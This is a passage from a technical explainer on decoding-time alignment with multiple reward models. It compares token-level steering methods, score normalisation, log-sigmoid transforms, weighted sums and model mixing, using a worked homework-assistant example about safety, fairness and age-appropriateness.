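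Errors in the values matter because tilting exponentiates them. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if no estimate is wrong by more than η, the errors can shift at most tanh(η/2β) of the next token's probability. With β at 0.5 and errors of up to 0.25, that is 24 per cent in the worst case, and it can recur at every token. Controlled decoding held up quite well when they added random noise to the estimates. On one dataset, the share of harmless replies fell from 90.5 per cent without noise to 89 per cent with the most noise. But their setting corresponds to a β of 5, at which the values and their errors have little effect.

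### Training on openings

Rashid and colleagues propose a different remedy, which Chittepu and colleagues call PARGS. They take pairs of replies that people have compared, cut both off after i tokens, and train the reward model to prefer the opening of the winning reply. They do this for every length i, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The labels are often misleading about individual openings. Two replies may begin with the same harmless sentence, and one may lose because of its last line. Rashid and colleagues show that these errors average out with unlimited data. The difference between two openings' scores then gives the probability that a reply beginning with one would beat a reply beginning with the other.

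That probability describes the replies in the dataset, but during generation the system needs information about how the base model would continue, which a value function provides.

### Reward models that are language models

*GenARM* (2024) introduced the autoregressive reward model, which gives every token its own score from the start. It is a second language model, π_θ, and the reward for a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the reply's tokens:

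r(x,y) = Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Developers train the reward model on ordinary comparisons of complete replies. The loss is −log σ(β_r(log π_θ(chosen) − log π_θ(rejected))), where β_r is a constant that scales the difference. Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Because a reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the model also learns to score individual tokens.

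Putting this reward into the tilting formula gives the rule for the next token:

π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ∝ π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)^(1/β)

Suppose the text so far is "The Nazis". The base model gives "falsely" a probability of 0.1 and "blamed" 0.4, and a fairness model of this kind gives them 0.3 and 0.2. When β is 1, the products are 0.03 and 0.08, so "falsely" goes from a quarter as likely as "blamed" to three-eighths as likely. With several controls, the formula has one such factor per control, each raised to the power w_k/β.

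A language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary in one run, so each control needs one run per token regardless of the number of candidates. The total is K × L runs instead of N × K × L. *UniARM* (2026) notes that most practical language models have a suitable architecture for this. The reward model can also be much smaller than the model it steers. Lin and colleagues used reward models with 7 billion parameters to guide a frozen model with 65 billion.

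### Why tilting tokens is not tilting replies

The tilted distribution over whole replies maximizes the objective J. Tilting the distribution at each token instead generally produces a different distribution over replies.

To reproduce the whole-reply distribution exactly, the next token would need these probabilities:

p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ∝ π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · E[exp(r(x,y)/β)]

The average covers all the ways the base model might finish the reply after yₜ. A value function instead puts the average inside the exponential, as exp(E[r(x,y)]/β), and the two results can differ greatly.

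A base model might be equally likely to produce a steady opening, after which every reply scores 0.5, and a risky one, after which half the replies score 2 and half score −1. The average score is 0.5 in both cases, so a value function gives the openings the same value, and tilting by value leaves each with a probability of one half. When β is 0.5, the exact factor is exp(1), or 2.7, for the steady opening and (exp(4) + exp(−2))/2, or 27.4, for the risky one. Tilting whole replies therefore picks the risky opening 91 per cent of the time.

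The risky opening should get the higher probability because the system will keep steering the rest of the reply. After that opening, tilting gives the good ending a probability of 99.8 per cent. However, the value function averages over the endings that the base model would produce without steering.

With autoregressive reward models, the mismatch arises because the system rescales the probabilities at every token, and the product of these rescaling factors varies from reply to reply. Tilting whole replies instead divides them all by the same Z(x). For PARGS, Rashid and colleagues prove that each token's distribution is proportional to a ratio of two optimal distributions, one for openings of t tokens and one for openings of t − 1. These token distributions are not derived from a single distribution over whole replies.

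Computing the exact average for every candidate token is infeasible, so every practical method involves some mismatch. Mudgal and colleagues show that tilting by value exactly optimizes a different objective, which weighs the expected final score against the KL divergence one token at a time. The result may still be good, but the argument that combining separate reward models gives the same distribution as retraining on their weighted sum holds for whole replies and is only approximate at the token level. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call their calibrated penalty for harmful replies a heuristic when a token-level method uses it.

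### Comparing the token-level methods

Chittepu and colleagues tested ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q on the same small Llama model, with one set of scores for helpfulness and another for harm. They limited each method to the 50 most likely tokens at every step. They graded replies to 1,024 prompts twice, once with two larger reward models and once with GPT-4o-mini.

ARGS and PARGS did poorly on helpfulness under both kinds of grading. CD-Q was the best of the three under GPT-4o-mini's grading. Under the reward models' grading it was the most harmless, but all three methods made the model less helpful than it was without steering. Best-of-20 gave a better balance than any of them.

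Chittepu and colleagues attribute the ranking to how each method scores partial replies. ARGS applies a model trained on full replies, and PARGS assumes that an opening is as good or bad as the full reply, whereas CD-Q estimates the expected final score. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. They didn't test CD-FUDGE, which also trains on the outcome of one particular reply. They also gave the scores the same weight in all three methods, although that weight can steer strongly with one model and weakly with another.

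CD-Q's lead with GPT-4o-mini as the judge may mainly mean that its text reads better. GPT-4o-mini's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models' scores, which suggests that it was largely scoring general quality.

Rashid and colleagues had found the opposite order, with their own method ahead of ARGS and controlled decoding and about level with retraining. Chittepu and colleagues had to write their own version of CD-Q because no public code existed, so differences in implementation may explain part of the disagreement. There is stronger evidence that ARGS performs poorly. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) found that ARGS lowered a quality score from 0.696 for the base model to 0.607, while best-of-7 lowered it only to 0.674.

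### Speed

Karmakar and colleagues measured the overhead of adding controls. In their system, a small model proposes seven candidates for the next stretch of text. Each control has its own adapter, a small set of parameters added to a larger frozen model, and every adapter scores all seven candidates.

| System | Tokens per second | Time for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 24.5 | 8 seconds |
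| Seven candidates, one control | 4.83 | 41 seconds |
| Seven candidates, three controls | 2.13 | 94 seconds |

Exchanging one control for another took only 0.05 milliseconds, but each control after the first added about 0.13 seconds per token, which made generation slow. ARGS was not much faster, at 4.05 tokens per second. Lin and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown with autoregressive reward models.

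Son and colleagues timed a model with 2 billion parameters on one graphics processor, with 16 candidates and blocks of 16 tokens. The base model alone took 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens, best-of-16 took 1.0 and ordinary controlled decoding took 3.14. Their method, which recalculates the weights for every block to favour the control that is doing worst, took 3.28. Recalculating the weights therefore added less than 5 per cent to the time for ordinary controlled decoding, and nearly all the time went on generating and scoring the blocks.

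Mudgal and colleagues had expected the block method and best-of-N to process text at similar speeds for the same number of candidates. In these timings the block method was three times slower, probably because the system has to stop and score after each block. At those rates, a user waiting for a 256-token reply would see the first block after half a second and the last after 8 seconds. Best-of-16 would show nothing for 2.6 seconds and then the entire reply, when the block method would have written about a third of its own. For a 1,000-token essay, the user would wait 10 seconds with best-of-16, but the first block would still appear after half a second.

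## Putting separately trained scores on a common scale

In the homework example, the operator gave the three reward models equal weights, but the safety scores largely determined the outcome because they ranged from −2 to 4, while the fairness scores ranged only from −0.4 to 0.3. These ranges were an unplanned result of training, and a second safety model trained with other settings might have had a range half as wide.

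### Zeros and units

An ordinary reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect how the system chooses among replies to one prompt. Adding 10 to every safety score multiplies every reply's safety factor by the same amount, and the rescaling by Z(x) cancels this change.

The unit causes more trouble. If one reply scores 3 points higher than another on safety, labellers would pick it as the safer one about 95 times in 100. The gap doesn't measure how much safer the reply is, or how much the operator should care. If labellers nearly always agree about safety but often disagree about fairness, the safety scores will spread further apart, even when unfairness is the more serious fault.

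Reward models trained in other ways use still other units. Arif and colleagues' age model gives scores from 1 to 5, and Hall and colleagues' fairness model gives scores from 0 to 1. If an operator adds these scores without rescaling them, a one-point difference on the age scale counts as much as the full range of the fairness scale.

Even a single model can separate good replies from bad ones by a wider margin on some criteria than on others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B judge whether replies met various criteria, and used the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" as the score. For each criterion, they measured the gap between the average scores of replies that met it and replies that didn't. The gap averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria.

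### Weight times spread

A control's influence on the choice is its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores among the candidates. To see why, let m_k be the mean of control k's scores over the candidates and d_k their standard deviation. Any candidate's score is then r_k = m_k + d_k·z_k, where z_k is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The weighted sum becomes:

Σ_k w_k r_k = Σ_k (w_k d_k) · z_k + Σ_k w_k m_k

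The last term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one wins. The weight on z_k is w_k d_k instead of the w_k the operator intended.

In the homework example, the standard deviations are 2.12 for safety, 0.27 for fairness and 0.79 for age. With equal weights, safety therefore has about two-thirds of the influence, age a quarter and fairness 9 per cent. *ParetoSlider* (2026), a paper on image generation, derives the same distortion, in which the ratio of two controls' spreads multiplies the ratio of their weights.

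An operator could correct for this by hand, dividing each weight by the typical spread of that control's scores, but the spread varies from prompt to prompt. For example, candidate answers to a question about lock-picking may differ greatly in safety, while candidate soup recipes hardly differ.

### Normalising within the batch

Batch normalisation measures the spread afresh each time. For each control, the software takes the scores of the candidates it is currently comparing, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

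z_k = (r_k − m_k) / (d_k + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every control's scores now have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so w_k d_k equals w_k. Karmakar and colleagues prove that with this standardization, multiplying a reward model's raw scores by any positive number, or adding any constant to them, leaves the ranking unchanged.

The operator has to apply the weights after standardizing the scores, because a weight applied earlier multiplies the score, the mean and the standard deviation alike, and cancels out. *RVPO* (2026) points this out for yes-or-no criteria, where a weight of 0.3 marking a criterion as "optional" would have no effect.

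Rescaling each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 is simpler but isn't equivalent. *SCORE* (2025), which normalises two rewards while a frozen audio model generates, notes that scores with the same range can still have very different distributions. A single candidate with an extreme score can leave all the others bunched near one end of the range.

Here is the homework example again, with the four replies as the batch, equal weights and β still at 0.5.

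| Reply | Safety | Fairness | Age | Average | Probability after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: graphic account | −1.41 | 1.10 | −1.26 | −0.53 | 0.11 |
| B: plain account | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| C: refusal | 1.41 | −1.46 | 1.26 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| D: stereotype | 0.00 | −0.37 | −0.63 | −0.33 | 0.08 |

The plain account now has the highest average, and its probability rises from 0.27 to 0.61. The refusal falls from 0.63 to 0.19.

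But the graphic account has risen from 0.02 to 0.11. The normalised averages are about half as spread out as the raw ones, so they have less effect at the same β. Halving β to 0.25 brings the graphic account back to 0.02 and gives the plain account 0.75 and the refusal 0.21. An operator who turns on normalisation should expect to retune β.

Even when controls have equal influence, two that agree can outweigh a third. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how closely each reward tracks the combined score, and the formula includes the covariances between the rewards. In the homework example, the safety and age scores are mostly higher for the same replies, while the fairness score tends to be higher for the others. After normalisation, the combined score has a correlation of 0.96 with age and 0.76 with safety. Its correlation with fairness improved from −0.82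 to −0.41 but is still negative.

### Evidence from Swiss-Knife

Karmakar and colleagues built normalisation into Swiss-Knife, the system whose speed the previous section reported. Each adapter's score for a candidate depends on how much likelier the adapter makes its tokens than the frozen model does:

r_k = (0.1 / L) · Σₜ [log π_k(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

L is the candidate's length in tokens, and π_k is the model with adapter k switched on. Swiss-Knife normalises these scores across the seven candidates and takes their weighted sum.

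The software then pairs candidates off for five rounds, as in a chess tournament, and updates each one's rating after every match, rather than just picking the highest total. Half of the score difference in a match comes from the controls and half from fluency, measured by the probability the small proposing model assigned to the text. Finally, the software draws one candidate at random, favouring those with high ratings and high control scores. The pairwise matches are meant to limit the effect of errors in individual scores.

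To test normalisation, Karmakar and colleagues switched it off and ran 60 prompts under seven sets of weights for the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness controls. Three sets put all the weight on one control, three split it between two, and one gave each control a third. This produced 420 replies to compare with 420 from the normal system. A judge model graded the replies from 0 to 1.

| Control | Median spread of raw scores | Influence at a nominal third | Grade with normalisation | Grade without |
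|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (graded as quality) | 0.0035 | 39% | 0.792 | 0.596 |
| Honesty | 0.0008 | 9% | 0.660 | 0.414 |
| Harmlessness (graded as safety) | 0.0050 | 52% | 0.963 | 0.971 |

The pattern fits the influence formula. Honesty, which had the narrowest spread, lost the most, followed by helpfulness. The change in safety was small enough to be due to chance.

But the experiment removed normalisation everywhere in the system, and Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't isolate the step between reward models. Their own breakdown suggests that this step explains little of the loss. When one control has all the weight, the scale of the others can't matter. Yet an overall grade that combines the three fell by about 0.20 on average in those settings, compared with 0.22 in the mixed ones. With all the weight on honesty, the honesty grade still fell from 0.649 to 0.396.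 (The breakdown compares 120 prompts with normalisation to 60 without, so these figures are approximate.)

A likelier cause is the final draw, which adds the tournament ratings to the control scores. With normalisation, the two were about the same size. Without it, the ratings were 524 times larger, so the control scores had practically no effect on the draw. Fluency probably outweighed the control scores in the matches too, since the adapters' scores differed by only a few thousandths. The ablation is good evidence for normalising quantities before adding them, but weak evidence that mismatched reward models caused the damage here.

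Even with normalisation, the weights didn't control the grades very well. Across the seven settings, the rank correlation between the weight on a control and the grade it achieved was 0.21 with normalisation and −0.01 without, and with so few settings even 0.21 could be due to chance. Putting all the weight on honesty produced a lower honesty grade than two of the mixed settings did.

Ichihara and colleagues come closer to isolating this step, although they were retraining models. They compared normalising the sum of the rewards with normalising each reward before adding them. One task was to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. When only the sum was normalised, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese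 characters. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

When Ichihara and colleagues trained a model without normalising each reward separately, GPT-4o-mini preferred its output to the original model's in 35.6 per cent of comparisons. With separate normalisation, the figure was 68.8 per cent. *GDPO* (2026) uses the same separate normalisation in training.

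### Small differences and noisy scores

Dividing by the spread enlarges small differences between scores, whether or not those differences mean anything. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight replies, seven of which have the same score on some reward while the eighth scores slightly lower. After normalisation the eighth gets −2.47, whether it was 0.01 or 0.5 behind.

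Suppose the homework assistant is choosing among seven versions of a sentence about the date of the Treaty of Versailles. All seven suit a 12-year-old, and their age scores differ only by noise. Batch normalisation applies the full weight of the age control to that noise, and a system that works in blocks repeats this at every block.

Fan and colleagues tested whether giving the criteria equal weight helps under favourable conditions. They used the true labels to rescale each criterion's scores so that replies that failed it averaged 0 and replies that met it averaged 1. The correct ranking was by the number of criteria met, so each criterion counted equally. Rescaling still lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly, from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. This is partly because rescaling divides a criterion's scores by the original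 gap between the two averages, which enlarges the noise when that gap is small.

This rescaling differed from batch normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation and needs no labels, but the same risk applies. Stretching a narrow spread of scores is right if training left the reward model with a small scale, but it amplifies noise if the model barely distinguishes between the replies. The spread alone doesn't show which is the case.

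Fan and colleagues propose clipping instead. Their method estimates typical low and high scores from the current candidates and cuts off anything beyond them, with a common limit on how far any one criterion can separate two replies. This reduces the influence of extreme scores without magnifying small differences. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads documents, says that normalising each reward separately "did not work for our reward". As a compromise, the revised version still normalises the scores but sets a minimum for the standard deviation and clips the results.

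Normalisation can also make the ranking of two replies depend on a third, even one that nobody wants. Removing the graphic account from the homework example, with the other three scores on each control unchanged, shrinks the spread of the safety scores from 2.12 to 1.41. This increases the refusal's normalised lead on safety. The refusal now averages 0.42 and the plain account 0.26, whereas the plain account was ahead before.

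An operator can instead measure the spread of each reward model's scores once, over many prompts, and always divide by that fixed number. The order of two replies then no longer depends on the rest of the batch, and a trivial difference in age scores stays small. The drawback is that a reward model has little influence on prompts where its scores barely vary, though this is often what an operator would want.

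*InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its position, from 0 to 1, among the scores of the base model's replies to the same prompt. Every reward model's positions then have the same distribution, whatever its original units. But this loses the distances between scores. In the homework example, counting ties as half, the refusal averages 0.65 and the plain account 0.62, partly because the reply that comes last on fairness gets the same position however far behind it is.

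### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead start from the probability that a reply is good on every control. They choose a reference reply for each prompt and call a reply good on a control if labellers would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a reply is good on control k is σ(r_k − r_k,ref), where r_k and r_k,ref are the scores of the reply and the reference on that control.

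The target is the base model's distribution with each reply's probability multiplied by P(good)^(1/β). Tilting by a score u multiplies it by exp(u/β), so the two match if u = log P(good). For several controls, the chance that a reply is good on all of them is the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u(x,y) = Σ_k log σ(r_k(x,y) − r_k,ref(x))

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given prompt and reply, the judgments on different controls are independent. Overlapping controls break this assumption. For example, safety and fairness both cover stereotypes, so the product understates the probability that a stereotyped reply is good on both.

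Well below the reference, the transformed score falls about as fast as the raw one. Above it, the transformed score levels off towards zero, so further gains in the raw score add almost nothing. Wang and colleagues compare a reply that beats the reference 99 per cent of the time with one that beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. With β at 1, using raw scores multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first by about ten, compared with only 1.01 for transformed scores.

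Flattening also prevents a very high score on one control from offsetting a poor score on another. In a second example, one reply beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two controls, while another does so 99 per cent of the time on the first control but only 45 per cent on the second. Their raw scores have the same sum, so tilting leaves their relative odds unchanged. After the transformation, the odds of the balanced reply relative to the other rise by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

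In the homework example, with every reference score set to zero, this is what happens to the refusal's lead over the plain account:

| Control | Raw lead | Lead after log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3.0 | 0.295 |
| Fairness | −0.6 | −0.315 |
| Age | 0.5 | 0.161 |
| Sum | 2.9 | 0.141 |

The refusal keeps only a small lead, with a 29 per cent chance of being good on all three controls against 25 per cent for the plain account. The transformation reduces the large safety score, but it doesn't stretch the narrow fairness scale as batch normalisation does.

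Whether the child gets the refusal then depends on the procedure. Tilting the base model by the summed scores with β at 0.5 gives the plain account a probability of 61 per cent and the refusal 27 per cent, because the base model writes the plain account three times as often. Best-of-N would still return the refusal whenever it was among the candidates.

The zero reference points were chosen for convenience, and zero has no special meaning on an ordinary reward model's scale. Wang and colleagues found that a constant reference of zero gave worse results than the raw scores. They recommend references based on actual replies to the prompt. For harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used a score that only 15 per cent of the original model's replies would exceed. When combining the two in best-of-N, they used the median score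 of the original model's replies for both.

These choices strongly affect the result. If the operator uses the refusal itself as the safety reference in the homework example, the plain account falls far below it, and the refusal's lead rises from 0.14 to 2.2. If the operator uses medians as the references for all three controls, the lead is 0.41. The reference also acts as a weight, because a control with a low reference soon stops affecting the choice, which then depends on the other controls.

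Wang and colleagues tested best-of-N with up to 191 candidates, counting a reply as a success if it beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of transformed scores did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, and the replies it selected more often had balanced scores. This gain came from choosing among replies, without changing the model that wrote them. The grader was a larger reward model trained on the same human preference dataset as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their mistakes.

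### When every candidate is bad

If every safety score in the homework example were 8 points lower, the four replies would score −10, −7, −4 and −7. If zero is the line between safe and harmful, all four would be harmful. Batch normalisation would still turn these scores into −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0, so the system would pick the same reply as before.

Raw scores would lead to the same choice, since the constant cancels there too. But anyone who checked a raw score of −4 would see the problem, if the reward model has a meaningful zero. A normalised score of 1.41 shows only that the reply scored higher than the others.

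Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose a way to give a preference-trained score such a zero. Labellers see the replies to a prompt and either choose one or reject them all. The reward model is trained on both kinds of response, and a reply's score is the log-odds that a labeller would choose it over rejecting everything. A positive score means the reply is acceptable for that prompt. The standard a reply must meet can vary with the prompt, because people tolerate more from a poem than from an answer about medicine.

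Rho and Lee tested this on continuations of film reviews, using a very small language model and a sentiment classifier in place of the labellers. Even with a meaningful zero, best-of-N accepted more bad replies as the number of candidates grew, although average quality improved. Over 1,000 prompts, it selected 104 unacceptable replies with scores above zero when there was one candidate, and 210 when there were 32.

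An operator who normalises should therefore also keep the raw scores, check them against an absolute minimum, and use the normalised scores only to choose among the replies that pass.

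## Weighted sums and the max–min rule

Once the scores are on the same scale, the system still has to use them to choose a reply. The usual rule takes a weighted sum of each reply's scores and picks the reply with the highest total. The main alternative, the max–min rule, picks the reply whose lowest score is highest.

### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights sets how much gain on one score makes up for a loss on the other. If safety has a weight of 0.5 and fairness 0.25, a reply that is one point worse on safety can make up for it by being two points better on fairness. When the software picks the reply with the highest total, only the ratios of the weights matter. But in tilting, their scale matters too, because doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. It is therefore simplest to make the weights add up to one and let β alone set the overall strength.

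The software can read new weights with every request. Karmakar and colleagues note that editing them adds no overhead, even in their slow system. The homework assistant could use equal weights for the 12-year-old, but drop the age control for the child's teacher and split the weight between safety and fairness. With the normalised scores and β at 0.5, the teacher gets the graphic account 25 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the child.

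When the software always picks the response with the highest total, a small change in the weights can change which one it picks. With equal weights, it picks the plain account. If safety's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.36 and the other two fall to 0.32, it picks the refusal.

### Sweeping the weights

An operator who doesn't know the right weights can try many and compare the results. In the homework example, the reply with the stereotype scores no higher than the plain account on any control and lower on two, so it can't win under any set of positive weights. Each of the other three replies beats every rival on at least one control. Those three make up the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where any improvement on one control means doing worse on another.

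Tilted distributions also have a frontier, measured in average scores. In this table, the weight shifts from fairness to safety in equal steps, with age-appropriateness left out. The table uses the normalised scores and β = 0.5.

| Weight on safety | Average safety | Average fairness | Chance of plain account | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.02 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
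| 0.5 | −0.24 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.22 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.06 | −1.04 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

The first step lowers average fairness by 0.14 and the last by 0.82. An operator who tried only these five settings would learn much more about the high-fairness end of the frontier than about the low-fairness end.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) explain why in *SURF*. In the simplest case, the outcome moves at a speed equal to the variance of the difference between the two scores, divided by β, apart from a factor that depends only on the weights. It therefore moves fastest when the distribution is split between replies that favour opposite controls. Their method measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes and chooses new weights to even them out. They tested it by tuning a small language model to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the source. The standard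 deviation of the distances, as a share of their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. They had to tune the model for each weighting, whereas with a frozen model the operator would only need to generate new samples.

A sweep can also show that the weights have very little effect. Across the seven settings that Karmakar and colleagues tried, their system's overall grade varied by 0.028. The frozen model's grade varied by 0.030, although that model ignores the weights. Without this comparison, an operator could mistake noise for an effect of the weights.

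### Mixing models tuned for single controls

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine language models instead of scores. Their method, multi-objective decoding or MOD, starts from several copies of the base model, each tuned for one control. Suppose each copy has reached the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same β:

π_k(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_k(x,y)/β) / Z_k(x)

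Raise each copy's probability to the power w_k and multiply the results:

∏ₖ π_k(y|x)^(w_k) = π_ref(y|x)^(w₁ + … + w_K) · exp(Σₖ w_k r_k(x,y)/β) / ∏ₖ Z_k(x)^(w_k)

If the weights add up to one, the first factor is π_ref(y|x). The last factor is the same for every reply, so rescaling removes it. This leaves the tilted distribution for the weighted sum of the rewards.

MOD applies the formula one token at a time and picks the token with the highest product. Suppose the text so far is "The Nazis". The copy tuned for fairness gives "falsely" a probability of 0.3 and "blamed" 0.2, while the copy tuned for age gives them 0.1 and 0.4. With equal weights, the products are √(0.3 × 0.1) = 0.17 and √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28, so MOD picks "blamed". It picks "falsely" once the weight on fairness exceeds 0.77.

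Unlike a system that adds reward models to one base model, MOD needs no reward models while it generates text. It also doesn't have to score candidates one by one, which is true of systems with autoregressive reward models too. The base model drops out of the formula, so it doesn't have to run. But developers must tune a language model for every control, and these models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A new base model would need a new set of tuned models, whereas a reward model for finished replies can score any model's text.

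MOD has the problem of scale too. The logarithm of π_k contains r_k/β, so a copy tuned on widely spread scores has more influence than its weight alone would give it. The operator also no longer has separate scores to normalise.

The derivation assumes perfectly tuned copies. Shi and colleagues prove that if no copy's log-probability for a reply is off by more than L, the objective falls by at most 2·exp(C)·L, where C is a bound on how far the copies are from the base model. They also acknowledge that choosing one token at a time may give worse results than the whole-reply formula implies.

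Shi and colleagues tuned copies of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and tried eleven weightings for each pair of goals. For summaries, MOD's frontier was generally better than the frontiers from retraining on the weighted sum or averaging the copies' parameters. For harmlessness and humour, MOD beat parameter averaging but not retraining. With three goals weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher than that of parameter averaging. These scores came from reward models, and Shi and colleagues warn that higher rewards alone don't prove that a method is better, because of over-optimisation.

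A mixture of models can perform worse than any of them does alone. Shi and colleagues combined three models, tuned for programming, safety and general quality. With 75 per cent of the weight on the programming model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the programming model alone. With equal weights, it scored 22.0, below even the safety model (26.2) and the general model (27.4).

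The weights only have to add up to one, so some can be negative. When Shi and colleagues changed the weights from 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness to 5 and −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the model wrote enthusiastically about burning down a house. An operator who lets users set the weights should reject negative ones.

MOD did badly when Karmakar and colleagues used it as a baseline. It had the highest safety grade of the six methods, 0.991, but it refused 66.6 per cent of prompts, while the frozen model refused 29.9 per cent. The problem probably lies in the tuned copies or in how the baseline ran them, rather than in the mixing. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOD runs only the copy tuned for helpfulness, and its overall grade was still only 0.494, against 0.767 for the frozen model.

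### Mixing policies during training

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues for training on each reward separately. When developers instead add the rewards and train one policy (a model's probability distribution over replies) on the sum, conflicting rewards compete in the same update to the model's parameters. Liang and colleagues think this produces a compromise that is mediocre at everything.

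Their system, PRISM, has one positive policy per reward and a single negative policy, which learns to produce replies that fail on at least one reward. All of them share one language model, and a short learned prefix tells it which policy to follow. To choose a token, the software combines the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token:

z = Σₖ α_k z_k − γ z₋

The α_k are the weights on the positive policies and γ is the weight on the negative one, with Σₖ α_k − γ = 1. Subtracting z₋ lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under the negative policy.

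Liang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on helpfulness and safety, and compared PRISM with three ways of combining the rewards before training. PRISM scored highest for both usefulness and harmlessness on all three test sets. Its average of the two scores was 3.41 on one set, compared with 3.26 for the next-best method, but on another set the difference was only 5.61 to 5.57. In a separate test of tool use, they changed the weights on correctness, format and length without further training. Each quality scored highest when its weight was 0.55 and the other two were 0.25.

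The title overstates the difference between mixing policies and mixing rewards. If the policies are perfectly trained and the negative policy is left out, both methods give exactly the same distribution, so any advantage must come from the negative policy or from easier training. In the tool-use test, removing the negative policy lowered one measure of accuracy from 36.2 to 34.8 per cent and another from 53.5 to 52.8, so easier training probably matters more. PRISM trains the shared language model, so rewards can compete over its parameter updates. A system that steers a frozen model has no such updates, so PRISM's results are not evidence against adding up reward models' scores there.

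The same algebra works for image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, drawing each slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Blend*, blend the steps of models tuned for different rewards, using weights the user sets. Their derivation swaps an average and an exponential, the same approximation used with value functions for text. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, avoid this approximation by defining the objective one step at a time. A weighted product of normal distributions is itself normal, with variance σ² = 1/Σₖ(w_k/σ_k²) and mean σ² · Σₖ(w_k μ_k/σ_k²), so the software can compute each step exactly. With equal weights on the two rewards, their images scored 0.61 for matching the prompt and 0.26 for looking attractive, while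 averaging the models' parameters gave 0.38 and 0.04. Running two models doubled the time per image to about 10 seconds.

### When the system must pick one reply

Suppose a child asks a question and the system has three candidate replies, each scored from 0 to 1 for age-appropriateness and fairness. The first suits the child's age perfectly but leaves a stereotype uncorrected. The second corrects the stereotype in language that no child could follow. The third is passable on both measures. Let w be the weight on age-appropriateness.

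| Candidate | Age | Fairness | Weighted sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, stereotype uncorrected | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Corrected, adult language | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the balanced reply. The balanced reply is still on the Pareto frontier, because neither of the other two replies matches it on both controls, and most parents would choose it.

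On a graph of the two scores, the balanced reply lies just below the line joining the other two. If it scored 0.55 on both controls, it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it. Karmakar and colleagues prove that for every candidate on the convex hull of the frontier, its outer boundary, some weighting selects that candidate, and that normalisation doesn't change which candidates are on the hull. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same limit for multi-objective optimisation in general. *ParetoHqD* (2025) adds that where the frontier curves inwards, only its endpoints can have the highest weighted sum.

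This is compatible with a result from Jiang and colleagues, whose analysis of frontier sweeps shows that for policies with a KL penalty, changing the weights reaches every point on the frontier. They measure averages over a whole distribution. A system that gives half its users the first reply and half the second averages 0.5 on both controls, which is better than 0.45, but half the children still read an uncorrected stereotype and the other half can't follow the answer.

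Tilting at least gives the balanced reply some chance. But if the base model writes all three replies equally often, the balanced one's probability is always below a third, whatever the weights and β.

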